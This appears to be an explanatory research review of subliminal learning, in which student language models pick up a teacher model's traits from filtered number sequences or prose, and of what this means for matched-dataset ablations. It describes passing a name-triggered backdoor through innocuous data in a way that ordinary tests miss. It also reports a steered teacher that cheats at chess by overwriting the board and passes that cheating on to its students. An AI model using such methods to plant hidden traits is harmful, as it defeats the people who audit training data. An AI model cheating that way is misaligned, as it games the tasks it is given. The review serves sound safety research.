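# Hidden trait transmission and the claim that two AI training sets match in content

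## What it means for two training sets to match

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, and repeats. Developers first train it on an enormous body of general text, then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a much smaller set of examples, usually prompts paired with the responses they want. Each step of fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make those responses slightly more probable.

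AI safety researchers often want to know which part of the fine-tuning data produces which part of the resulting behaviour. They usually train two copies of a model on datasets that differ in one ingredient, then compare the copies. This is a matched-content ablation, and its conclusion depends on the claim that the two datasets otherwise match. Two findings have made that claim harder to defend. A model can pick up a trait of the model that wrote its training data, even from text that never mentions the trait. A narrow set of readable examples can also change a model's behaviour in ways that nobody who read them expected.

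### Training on text that another model wrote

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) note in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that developers increasingly fine-tune language models on text from other language models. The model that writes the text is called the teacher, and the model that trains on it is called the student. Researchers who want text with a particular slant often put instructions in a system prompt at the start of the teacher's conversation, then remove the prompt before training the student on the rest.

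What the student learns from such text is broader than its subject matter. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) sets out why: fine-tuning on a teacher's text is a form of distillation, a technique for making one model imitate another's outputs. In full distillation the student learns to match the teacher's whole probability distribution at every token. It does so by minimising the average, over text the teacher produces, of

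log P_teacher(token) − log P_student(token)

where each P is the probability that a model gives to the teacher's token after the text so far. The first term does not depend on the student's weights, so training can drop it. What remains, −log P_student(token), is the loss that ordinary fine-tuning minimises. Nothing in that formula separates what a sentence says from how it says it. A teacher's habit of choosing "large" over "big" counts towards the loss, and so does a slight preference for 412 over 413.

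### The logic of an ablation

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether telling a model who it is makes it behave better. It trains one model on 5,000 conversations in which an assistant behaves well, plus 1,000 passages describing what the assistant values, whether it is its weights or the running program, and how it relates to its other copies. It trains another model on the 5,000 conversations alone. The laboratory then tests both models in new situations. The model trained on the self-description misbehaves in 4% of them and the other in 11%, and the laboratory attributes the seven-point difference to the self-description.

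Setting aside interactions, the gap between the arms is the effect of the self-description plus the effect of every other difference between them. The laboratory's inference assumes that those other differences have no net effect. Any unintended difference that could produce the gap is a confound, and even this simple design has several. The first arm contains more text, so its model trains for longer. The laboratory could pad the second arm with 1,000 neutral passages, but these would differ in topic and voice. Worse, if the teacher had the self-description in its system prompt while it wrote the first arm's conversations, then the "same" good behaviour comes from a differently instructed writer. Using the identical 5,000 conversations in both arms fixes that problem, but the dispositions of the teacher that wrote the first arm's 1,000 extra passages remain a possible confound.

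Social scientists have met a similar difficulty with human readers. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, point out that calling a hypothetical country "a democracy" also changes what survey respondents believe about its location. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, argue more generally that text "inherently conflates treatment and covariate information", so a naive comparison of two texts gives a biased estimate of the effect of any one feature. Having a language model write both versions does not solve this. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that telling a model to change one concept can also shift correlated concepts, because the model has learned which words go together in real writing.

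Self-descriptions are hard to match because they combine several features. *The Quine Test* (2026) compared giving a model its own self-description with giving it unrelated passages of the same length. A score for how closely the model kept to its baseline fell from 0.979 to 0.954 with a text on ocean currents, to 0.926 with another model's self-description, and to 0.918 with its own. Length therefore cannot explain the whole drop. But a self-description also has a first-person voice and often contains directives or rules about refusing requests, and a passage on ocean currents controls for none of these. The padding in the invented experiment would have the same problem.

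### Seven ways in which datasets can match

"Matched" can mean several things, and a study that establishes one of them has not thereby established the others.

| Level | The two datasets match if | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | the same questions or requests appear in both | anything in the responses |
| Topic | both deal with the same subject, such as medical advice | the particular questions and answers |
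| Length and format | they have equally many examples of similar size and layout | what the text says |
| Behaviour shown | the assistant does the same things in both | the reasons it gives and the words it uses |
| Meaning | a reader, human or model, judges paired texts equivalent | wording, rhythm, punctuation |
| Provenance | the same model wrote both, under the same instructions and with the same filtering and rewriting | whatever the prompts asked for, and chance |
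| Full statistical distribution | both are random samples from one and the same source of text | chance alone |

A match at one level does not always imply a match at another. Two datasets can share a teacher but no topics, or share every prompt but come from different teachers. No ablation can fully match its two arms at the last level, because arms drawn from exactly the same distribution would not differ in the ingredient under study. It is reasonable to require this match only for the data meant to be common to both arms, which is easy when they reuse the same files and hard when a teacher writes that data twice.

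In practice, researchers mostly match what is easy to match. The best count comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) assembled 41 datasets that earlier papers report as producing the effect, and 30 of them pair good and bad answers to the same prompts. Of the 13 they used in their own experiments, 12 have a prompt-matched control. They also held the training settings and random seed constant across each pair. The one dataset without a prompt-matched control is the best known, insecure code, whose secure counterpart has the same topic and format but shares fewer than 5% of its prompts. This work covers only one part of the field, but it is careful work, and even here a matched control means the same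 prompts with different answers. That definition leaves open who wrote each set of answers and under what instructions.

Some studies also check meaning, typically by having a language model read every example. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, used one to keep preferences and intentions out of their identity statements, and inferred that later behavioural effects "cannot originate from the training data itself". A check on readable content cannot support so strong a conclusion. Gisler and colleagues had teacher models paraphrase fixed sentences, and discarded every paraphrase that a model judge scored at 0.95 or below for fidelity on a scale from 0 to 1. The student's preference for the teacher's favourite animal still rose by up to 19 percentage points. No human readers checked the paraphrases, so a subtle drift in meaning remains possible, but a second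 model judge rejected only about 2% of those the first had passed.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained two student models on answers to the same 11,000 prompts, with the same settings and seed. They varied only which model had written the answers.

### The number-sequence experiment of 2025

The idea that provenance matters in this way dates from July 2025, when Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues released a paper called *Subliminal Learning*. *Nature* published a version in 2026. Their main experiment has become a standard procedure, and three later papers, all from 2026, describe it in detail: *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría), *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues), and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA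 Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues).

1. The researchers give an ordinary model a system prompt that contains a trait. The owl version begins "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." The model with this prompt is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher for something that has nothing to do with owls. A typical request shows a few three-digit numbers, such as 378, 232, 489 and 550, and asks for more random ones.
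3. They filter the answers and keep only those that consist of numbers in the requested format, so that no word about owls can get through.
4. They take a fresh copy of the original model, without the owl prompt, and fine-tune it on the surviving sequences. This copy is the student. In the reproduction by van der Weijden and colleagues each teacher wrote 30,000 answers, of which the student trained on 10,000.
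5. They put 50 questions to the student, such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word", sample many answers to each, and count the owls.
6. They train a control student in the same way on number sequences from the original model without the owl prompt, and ask it the same questions.

Students of the owl teacher named the owl 48 percentage points more often than the baseline did, according to Gisler and colleagues' account of the original study. When earlier fine-tuning had made the teacher broadly misaligned, its student became misaligned too, even after the researchers removed numbers with unpleasant associations.

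A neutral-teacher control uses the same teacher model and the same prompts but no trait. Fine-tuning on thousands of number sequences might change a model's stated preferences whichever teacher generated them, and so might the filter or the format, but these affect the control student equally. The remaining difference between the students comes from the sentences about owls in the teacher's system prompt.

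By the table's criteria, the owl numbers and the control numbers match on the kind of prompt, topic, length, format, behaviour and readable meaning. They differ in one item of provenance. Their statistical distributions must also differ, because the students diverge, but the difference is hard to see. Van der Weijden and colleagues looked for it in numbers from a teacher that favoured pandas. The panda and control datasets both over-used the same numbers, mostly ones with consecutive digits such as 123 and 678. A simple classifier trained to tell the two sets of sequences apart scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The student still learned to favour pandas. Failing to tell two datasets apart is therefore weak evidence that they match, at least when the classifier is this simple.

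In the original work, the effect did not appear when teacher and student came from different base models. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost none of it in Ministral 8B, one of the three open-weight models they tested. Nief and colleagues, working with small open-weight models, found that it depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on to the weights. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it often disappeared when the system prompt at test time differed from the one in training. Although these limits are a poor reason to ignore the problem, they mean that an ablation's exposure to it depends on the training method, which is a reason to report that method.

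### Two threats that need different remedies

In hidden transmission, which Cloud and colleagues demonstrated, a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that does not express the trait in any readable way. This is easily confused with odd generalization, in which the relevant content is readable but its effect is unexpected. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes several cases of odd generalization. Training on outdated names for birds led a model to answer as if it lived in the nineteenth century, and a business-skills dataset used for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 turned out to increase dishonesty. Ye and colleagues also showed machine-learning researchers samples from 64 datasets and asked which behaviour each would induce. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%.

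Papers often group the two phenomena together. Ye and colleagues count subliminal learning among their surprising side effects and used methods derived from it to build part of their collection, so the 63% does not measure odd generalization alone. Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning a case of "weird generalization". However, for anyone trying to match two datasets, the next step depends on which phenomenon is involved.

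Reading the data more carefully does not protect against hidden transmission, because the text contains nothing to find. The remedies address how the data is produced. Researchers can use one teacher with the same instructions for both training sets, or add a control set from a neutral teacher. They can also choose a teacher from a different model family than the student, since *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports much weaker transfer across models. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking the data's provenance and testing the teacher for unwanted traits.

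None of this helps against odd generalization, where the effect comes from what the text says. Someone who typed out the list of old bird names by hand should expect to get much the same nineteenth-century model. A control that varies the readable content does help. One from the insecure-code work, which Domingues and colleagues include in their collection, keeps the insecure code but has the user ask for it for an explicitly educational purpose. Better forecasting would also help, and it looks feasible, since a leading language model got 86% on the same 64 datasets that human researchers struggled with. Because forecasts will sometimes fail, researchers also need to test the trained model well outside the subject of its training data.

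The two threats also damage the invented laboratory's conclusion in different ways. If the seven-point gap comes from hidden transmission, the self-description may have done nothing, and number sequences from the same teacher might have produced some of the same improvement. If the gap comes from odd generalization, the 1,000 passages did cause it, but perhaps through their solemn tone or their resemblance to fictional machines of good character. A different text that says the same things about what the model is might then leave its conduct unchanged.

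## Experiments in which only the teacher differs

An experiment on hidden transmission is like an ablation, except that no identifiable ingredient is removed from the data. The two arms use different teachers but the same kind of prompt and the same training settings, and neither dataset contains anything readable about the trait. Any difference between the students therefore shows how large an error a researcher could make by treating the datasets as matched.

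Dubiński and colleagues provide the clearest case. They trained two students on answers to the same 11,000 prompts and tested both on letter counting. Each question listed 11 to 13 English words, many of them obscure, and asked how many times a certain letter appeared in them. The correct answers ranged from 0 to 10 and were equally common, so a model that always answered "3" would score about 9%. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the open-weight model the researchers started from, scored 27.3%.

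The researchers made the teacher by fine-tuning a copy of Qwen on 39,600 solved letter-counting problems, which raised its letter-counting score to 97.6%. The teacher then answered unrelated requests from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions, and the researchers removed every prompt or answer containing words connected to spelling or letter counting. For the control, an ordinary copy of Qwen answered the same prompts. After training on text sampled from their respective teachers, the student of the letter-counting teacher scored 44.1% and the control student scored 26.6%.

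Practice at following instructions cannot explain the gap, since the control student had just as much of it. A teacher trained on thousands of one-number answers might write more tersely, so the two sets of answers may well differ in length or style, but terse answers about other subjects would not obviously help a student count letters. A simple hint about the task does not seem to explain the gap either. When the researchers gave the untrained model hints directly, for example that the true count is usually larger than it first appears, the best of their instructions brought it only to 29.8%.

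Transfer grew when Dubiński and colleagues restricted the LoRA add-on to the attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text. With this restriction on both teacher and student, the student reached 59.8%, which they compare with 27.3% for the untrained model. It also got 11.1% of questions right when the answer lay between 11 and 15, a range absent from the teacher's training, against 0.1% for the untrained model. They acknowledge that this restriction is not standard practice, so the 44.1% reached without it is a better guide to what might happen in an ordinary study.

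Even that figure comes from an extreme pair of teachers. One scored about 70 points higher than the other, and the higher-scoring teacher's student made up a quarter of the difference. Two copies of a model with slightly different system prompts would probably differ by much less. On the other hand, Dubiński and colleagues knew which skill to test. A researcher comparing two self-descriptions usually has no list of how the teachers differed, and so does not know where to look for the error.

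### Sampled text and the teacher's probabilities

The letter-counting students trained only on the tokens their teachers sampled. A developer who can run the teacher can instead use full distillation, which trains the student on the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token. Sampled text gives only a noisy estimate of these probabilities. Suppose a trait raises the teacher's probability of writing "7" next from 10% to 11%. A student trained on the probabilities gets this difference from a single position, while one trained on sampled text needs thousands of similar positions to distinguish it from chance. The training method therefore affects how an ablation's results should be interpreted. Most ablations use sampled text, but when a study uses the teacher's probabilities, comparing the two texts leaves out most of what the students trained on.

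Dubiński and colleagues used probabilities to select answers in their main test of a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-9B, the teachers, to answer in French if the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. The teachers answered in French on 95.5% of prompts with female names. Each teacher then continued number sequences, which contain neither names nor French. To select the answers most characteristic of the teacher, the researchers kept the half of the usable answers whose probability had risen most compared with the ordinary model. That left about 90,000 answers.

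Students of these teachers answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none of the prompts with male names or no name. The rate for female names ranged from 15.0% to 38.8% across the three runs. It was 20.2% for female names that the teacher had not trained on.

The French rule also passed through sampled text, but only weakly and after millions of examples. The researchers used a different teacher with the same rule and trained one student on 4.5 million number sequences. The student first answered in French after about 3.4 million of them. Its rate of French answers to prompts with female names peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%. An ablation with 10,000 examples is therefore unlikely to pass on the rule this way. More worryingly, the student answered 0.0% of all other prompts in French, so anyone who tested it only on ordinary questions would have found no French and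 might have concluded that the number sequences were harmless.

A third experiment used the chess benchmark ctfish, in which a model plays against a chess engine and can win only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. The researchers optimised a steering vector, a direction added to a model's internal activations, until Qwen3.6-27B tried to cheat in nearly every game. The steered teacher won 90.6% of its games. It then generated 100,000 number sequences, and three students trained on its probabilities. They tried to cheat in 58.3% of games on average and won 43.2%.

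This experiment has unusually good controls. One control student learned from an unsteered teacher, the standard neutral control. Others learned from teachers with random steering vectors of the same strength, which tested whether any disturbed teacher, not just one that cheats, would make its student cheat. The control students cheated in at most 7.3% of games, and the untrained model in 10.9%. With 64 games per student, the difference between those two figures means little, but the gap between 7.3% and 58.3% is far too large to be due to chance. However, the students trained on the teacher's probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show how much cheating the sampled numbers alone would have passed on.

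Another of their experiments compared the two methods on a skill that no language model could have learned beforehand. The researchers built a small neural network with random weights, which turns four whole numbers into four others, and trained a teacher on 50,000 examples of its behaviour. The teacher then wrote 250,000 continuations of word lists and 10,000 answers to general instructions. The researchers removed all digits from this text, along with any words that appeared in the task's prompt. They scored each model by R², the share of the variation in the correct outputs that its predictions account for. The teacher scored 0.92, the best linear formula 0.27, and a student trained on the teacher's probabilities 0.38. With two other random networks, such students scored 0.21 and 0.25, slightly worse than a linear formula.

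A student trained on sampled text from the first teacher scored 0.00, but it always answered with four whole numbers, as the task requires. The untrained model did so in 0.1% of cases. The student had learned the form of the answer from the sampled text, but nothing of the function. This is only one example, but habits such as the format of a reply probably leak between arms more readily than difficult skills do.

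### Training settings that change the result

Whether a student picks up a hidden trait also depends on how it trains. LoRA keeps a layer's original weights, W₀, fixed and adds a product of two thin matrices, so that the layer uses

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Training changes only the numbers in A and B. The rank, r, sets how many numbers they contain, and α is a scaling constant that the researcher chooses. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B students on number sequences at many ranks and found that transfer rose with the rank, peaked, then fell. The peak came at rank 8 when the teacher's trait was a love of cats and at rank 64 when it was a love of eagles. A love of dolphins did not transfer at any rank. Because transfer also disappeared under full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, they called the phenomenon "a LoRA artifact".

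Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. They found that transfer also depended on the optimizer, the rule that turns each error into a change in the weights. Transfer required an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, which scales the change separately for each weight, and did not occur with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses one scale for all weights.

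Both conditions now look too strict. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used Pythia-160M, a small open model, as the student and trained it on 10,000 number sequences from teachers that favoured dogs or lions. With LoRA, the preference transferred at least as well under SGD as under AdamW, a variant of Adam, once they had raised SGD's learning rate (the size of each training step) several hundredfold. When they trained all the weights, the preference still transferred under SGD, though more weakly, but AdamW produced no transfer at any of eight learning rates.

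Fully fine-tuned students that acquired the preference also became worse at predicting ordinary text, by roughly 1 to 4 nats per token. When a model gets worse by one nat, the typical probability it gives to the correct next token falls to about 37% of what it was. Few people would deploy such a model. The experiment refutes the claim that hidden transmission needs LoRA, but it provides little evidence about how often a sensible full fine-tuning run would produce it.

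There is stronger evidence that the amount of data matters. Tang and colleagues cite a follow-up in which transfer occurred at every rank, given a suitable learning rate and enough examples. In that follow-up too, full fine-tuning on 10,000 examples left the trait at baseline, and the trait passed on only with far more data. The inverted U may therefore arise partly because all ranks were compared at one learning rate, even though the best learning rate depends on the rank. For an ablation, full fine-tuning on a few thousand examples does seem to lower the risk, but it offers less protection as the dataset grows.

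The prompt matters as much as the optimizer. Nief and colleagues trained students on the wolf teacher's numbers under one of three system prompts: the standard one for Qwen ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant."), a version naming ChatGPT and OpenAI instead, and an empty one. They then tested every student under all three. At rank 32, the students' answers mentioned a wolf at these rates, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model:

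| System prompt in training | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with an empty prompt | Tested with the ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The student trained under the Qwen prompt lost nearly all of its extra preference for wolves when the prompt was empty. Even the remaining 12.9% may not come from transfer under the Qwen prompt, since the student from the ChatGPT row scored 13.0% in the same test. When tested under the Qwen prompt, two of the three students named wolves far less often than the untrained model did, although all three had trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. Training on numbers evidently shifts a model's answers in ways unrelated to the trait, so an untrained model is a poor substitute for a neutral-teacher control.

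The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. When Nief and colleagues replaced "Qwen" with "Claude" in both training and testing, the peak rate rose to 75.8%. It was 13.4% with a prompt that named nobody ("You are helpful.") and 10.8% with a paragraph of nonsense. Transfer was therefore strongest with prompts that told the model who it was. The context in the user's request also matters. When Tang and colleagues removed the example numbers from the requests that students saw in training but left the teacher's answers unchanged, average transfer after ten passes through the data fell by about half.

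These dependencies make it hard to interpret a failure to find transfer. Van der Weijden and colleagues suggest that something about Ministral 8B may protect it from transfer. But they trained every student with LoRA at rank 8, the setting at which Nief and colleagues found only a weak effect for eagles in Qwen. Nief and colleagues report no transfer in Llama 3.1, whereas Blank and colleagues found transfer in that model. To conclude that a model is immune, researchers would need to test a range of ranks, learning rates and prompts.

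In their reproduction, the size of the effect varied greatly with the trait. Students trained on numbers from a Qwen teacher that loved Donald Trump named him as their favourite politician about 78% of the time, compared with about 0.06% for control students. Chess moves also transmitted preferences, but more weakly than numbers did. Limiting the teacher to one-digit numbers strengthened the effect, although the researchers had expected a smaller range to leave less room for a signal. But Qwen students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than control students did. A hidden difference between arms could therefore mask a real effect of the ingredient as easily as imitate one.

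Nief and colleagues also found that the random seed used to generate the teacher's data mattered much more than the seed used to train the student, so two datasets from the same teacher, with the same instructions, can pass on noticeably different amounts of a trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained each teacher's five students on the same 10,000 examples, so the spread between those students doesn't include the variation between datasets. The same is true of any ablation that reports several training runs on a single pair of datasets. Generating each dataset several times with different seeds would take more compute, but it would show how much of the gap depends on the particular samples drawn.

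### Teachers from a different model

If hidden transmission relied entirely on quirks that teacher and student share, researchers could avoid it by choosing a teacher from another model family. The letter-counting experiment gives this idea some support. Dubiński and colleagues trained a different model, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, on the Qwen teacher's answers, and it scored 9.5%. A Nemotron control trained on the ordinary Qwen's answers scored 9.3%. Nemotron can learn the skill, since training it directly on counting problems raised its score to 80.9%. But it started at 9.8%, hardly better than always giving the same answer, while Qwen started with some ability that training could strengthen. The lack of transfer may reflect that difference as well as the change of family.

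For each of ten traits, Blank and colleagues extracted one steering vector from Qwen and another from OLMo. They then tested whether steering a model with its own vector helped it predict text the other model generated with the same trait. Steering OLMo with its own vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's number sequences. This fits their explanation of transfer, in which a student learns a steering vector from its teacher, but the evidence is indirect because the test measured prediction, not what an OLMo student would learn from Qwen's data.

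Tang and colleagues ran a much larger search. They used Pythia and OLMo models that only continue text and had no training as assistants, so they could measure the probability of "dog" after a phrase such as "My favorite animal is the". The teacher and student in each pair differed in their initial random weights, the order of their training data, the training text itself, their size, their architecture, or several of these. For each pair, the researchers trained many students with different settings, along with control students that learned from numbers generated by the untuned teacher.

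Most students whose teacher was a different model changed little, so an average could hide a rare but real effect. The researchers instead counted "exceedances". For each pair of models and each animal, they found the highest probability of naming that animal among all control students, whatever their training settings. A student of the biased teacher counts as an exceedance if its probability is higher than that. To estimate how many exceedances would occur by chance, they shuffled the biased and control labels 20,000 times among runs with the same settings and recounted each time. For example, when Pythia models differed in both starting weights and data order, 5,010 of 26,879 runs were exceedances, while only 5% of the shuffles produced more than 586.

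| Teacher and student | Runs that were exceedances | Median gain among them (percentage points) | Largest gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
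| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo, different starting weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and text | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

In every row, the number of runs that beat the best control was well above chance. So no single one of these shared properties is necessary for transfer, and earlier work's failure to find transfer between different models cannot be a general rule. But transfer was much weaker between different models than within one. The medians cover only the successful runs, and in most rows most runs did not beat the best control. A gain of 0.8 percentage points still matters in relative terms, because the smaller untuned Pythia models gave their favourite animals probabilities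 of only 0.11% to 1.24%. A single ablation with a teacher from another model would probably show little hidden transmission, with a small chance of showing a lot.

Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to larger assistants. First, the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training, which had also damaged the students' command of language. The OLMo models showed transfer too, however, and training barely damaged their command of language. Second, the traits were simple preferences, mainly for animals, and the models had at most about a billion parameters.

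The makers of the Pythia variants had released three of them as models with different starting weights. Tang and colleagues compared the saved files and found that all three had the same weights as the standard model at the first recorded training step, so they had to train replacements. Without this check, they would have counted transfer between models with the same starting weights as transfer between models with different ones.

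Training the student on the teacher's probabilities for each next token made transfer between different models far more common. In this part of the study, the student first wrote continuations of ordinary text, and the researchers discarded any that mentioned animals. The student then learned from the teacher's probabilities on the rest. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 generations. In 13 of the 30, a teacher from a different model had a stronger effect than a teacher built from the student's own model.

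Much of this may not be hidden transmission in the strict sense, because the teacher's probabilities for the word "bear" were raised even though the text didn't mention bears. When Tang and colleagues limited training to the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position and left out 43 animal names, almost none of the transfer from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M remained, though some remained between two copies of Pythia-160M. A laboratory that trains on probabilities therefore needs to filter them as well as the text.

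A laboratory also cannot find a safe teacher simply by testing candidates for the trait, and a teacher that has no effect on one student may still affect another. In the same series of experiments, the researchers gave teachers a preference for bears by training them on invented documents. Moving the relevant sentences from the end of each document to the beginning left the teachers' preference about as strong, but substantially reduced how much of it their students acquired. Pythia-160M passed the preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little of it from any of them.

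All the students in the table trained on numbers, which can carry little meaning. Ordinary prose has carried preferences across model families even after explicit mentions were filtered out, according to work that Tang and colleagues cite. Using a different teacher model is still a sensible precaution, particularly for students that train on sampled text, but an ablation that does so also needs a neutral-teacher control.

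### How much number frequencies carry

Two sets of number sequences can differ in how often each number occurs, or in how the numbers depend on the prompt and on one another. To separate these possibilities, Tang and colleagues took the first number from each of 10,000 answers by a biased teacher and counted how often each number occurred. They then took answers from the untuned model and replaced every number with one drawn at random in proportion to those counts. The resulting sequences had the teacher's frequencies, but no connection between a number and its neighbours or the prompt.

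These artificial sequences still passed on the preference. Across four animals and three Pythia models, they produced 40% to 92% as much transfer as the teacher's real answers. In four OLMo models, with a preference for elephants, they produced 5% to 36% as much. Transfer depended heavily on which numbers were common. When the researchers assigned the same set of frequencies to different numbers of the same length, transfer fell to near the control level in five of six comparisons.

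The Pythia percentages probably overstate how much frequencies contribute to the transfer. The biased teachers tended to stop early, so their real answers contained little more than one number on average, while the artificial ones contained about ten. For the dog preference in Pythia-160M, the artificial sequences kept 62% of the transfer, but 29% when each answer contained only one number.

Earlier experiments suggested the opposite. Tang and colleagues note that shuffling a teacher's numbers across all its answers, which preserves their overall frequencies, had sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano and in Qwen and Gemma models. The artificial sequences contain even less of the original information than shuffled ones do, so the results probably differ because of the models or how the teachers acquired their traits. This could also explain why van der Weijden and colleagues saw the same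 peaks in the panda lover's numbers and the control numbers from Qwen.

A researcher could therefore find a real mismatch between two arms by comparing how often each number or word occurs in them, at least in models like Pythia. Finding no mismatch would be much less informative. In the OLMo models, most of the transfer depended on something other than the frequencies of single numbers, so students trained on two arms with identical frequencies could still have learned different preferences.

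## Why text with the same meaning can teach different things

Suppose two teachers each write 10,000 rows of random-looking numbers. The first includes the number 347 in 10% of its rows, and the second in 12%. A reader couldn't identify the teacher from a single row but could from the totals, since about 1,000 rows contain 347 in the first set and about 1,200 in the second. The first teacher's total varies by chance with a standard deviation of 30, so 1,200 is more than six standard deviations above the 1,000 expected from that teacher.

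Training responds to such a difference because the loss adds up log probabilities. A row that contains 347 is 1.2 times as probable from the second teacher as from the first, and a row without it is 0.98 times as probable. Over 10,000 rows by the second teacher, these factors typically multiply to more than a billion. In natural logarithms, the average row contributes just 0.0021 to that total. This average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two teachers, counting only whether a row contains 347. For any two distributions P and Q over possible texts y,

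D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) [log P(y) − log Q(y)]

where the sum runs over every possible text. The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise.

### A prompt fits its own data best

The same quantity governs fine-tuning on text from a teacher with a system prompt, as Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) show in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. Let θ₀ be the original model's weights, s* the system prompt that gives the teacher its trait, x a request and y a response. For a model with weights θ and system prompt s, the expected loss on the teacher's responses is

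loss(θ, s) = H + D_KL( P_θ₀(y | x, s*) ‖ P_θ(y | x, s) )

with both terms averaged over the requests. H is the entropy of the teacher's responses, a measure of how unpredictable they are. Like the teacher's term in the distillation formula, it stays fixed, so reducing the loss means reducing the divergence.

In ordinary fine-tuning, the system prompt s stays at the student's default while the weights θ change. Hu and colleagues instead keep θ at θ₀ and vary s. The divergence is zero when s is s*, the prompt that generated the data, and can never be lower, so no other system prompt fits the data better. They also prove that no other prompt fits equally well, except for weights that random initialisation has zero probability of leading to. In their experiments with number sequences from animal-loving Qwen teachers, the average loss was 0.410 under the generating prompt and 0.516 under Qwen's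 default prompt.

The proof assumes that the teacher samples at temperature 1 (in proportion to its own probabilities), that nobody filters its responses, and that the loss is the population loss, an average over unlimited data. Most real datasets violate at least the last two assumptions. After filtering, or in a small sample, some other prompt might fit slightly better than the generating prompt. But even after Hu and colleagues removed badly formatted responses from their sequences, the generating prompt still fitted far better than the default.

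Two arms can use the same requests but teachers with different system prompts. Training then pulls each student towards behaving, with no special prompt, as the original model does under that student's teacher's prompt. The two students have the same target only if every possible response to those requests has the same probability under both prompts. A judge who finds each pair of responses equivalent in meaning has tested a much weaker condition. The invented laboratory would have this problem if its teacher rewrote the 5,000 conversations with the self-description in its system prompt. This argument does not establish how large the difference would be, and for many pairs of prompts it may be negligible.

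The difference does not show up reliably in individual rows. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* proves that text written under a biased prompt is, on average, more probable under that prompt than under neutral ones. This average advantage is a KL divergence, but individual rows can be more probable under a neutral prompt. In the paper's experiments, the correlation between a row's advantage and the effect of one training step on that row was only 0.05 to 0.27. When the researchers sorted the rows into ten groups by advantage and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average advantage and the student's movement towards the trait was 0.77 to 0.85. The experiments used only ten students per setting, but the results are what one would expect if weak signals add up across rows while the noise mostly cancels out.

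A student can also fail to acquire a trait that can be identified from its data. In Hu and colleagues' standard setup, two Llama students barely changed, although the teacher's trait was recoverable from the numbers. The same models acquired traits when the researchers added 16 random tokens or emojis to the system prompt in both training and testing. They also acquired traits when the researchers trained only the embedding matrix, the table that turns tokens into vectors. Finding no unwanted trait in one student is therefore weak evidence that two datasets match.

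### From a difference in numbers to a trait

The formula above covers only the requests in the training data. In principle, a student could learn to generate numbers like the teacher's without changing its answers about animals. Researchers have offered several explanations for why those answers often change too.

The oldest is a theorem by Cloud and colleagues about a teacher and student that start from the same weights. Suppose a small change in weights, Δ, gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix that describes how small changes in weights alter the model's outputs on the training requests. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is proportional to the step size. The inner product of this change with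 the teacher's is

Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the requests are about. It moves partly in the same direction unless the two changes are exactly perpendicular. If Δ was a gradient step that increased the teacher's preference for owls, the student's step will slightly increase the student's preference for them too.

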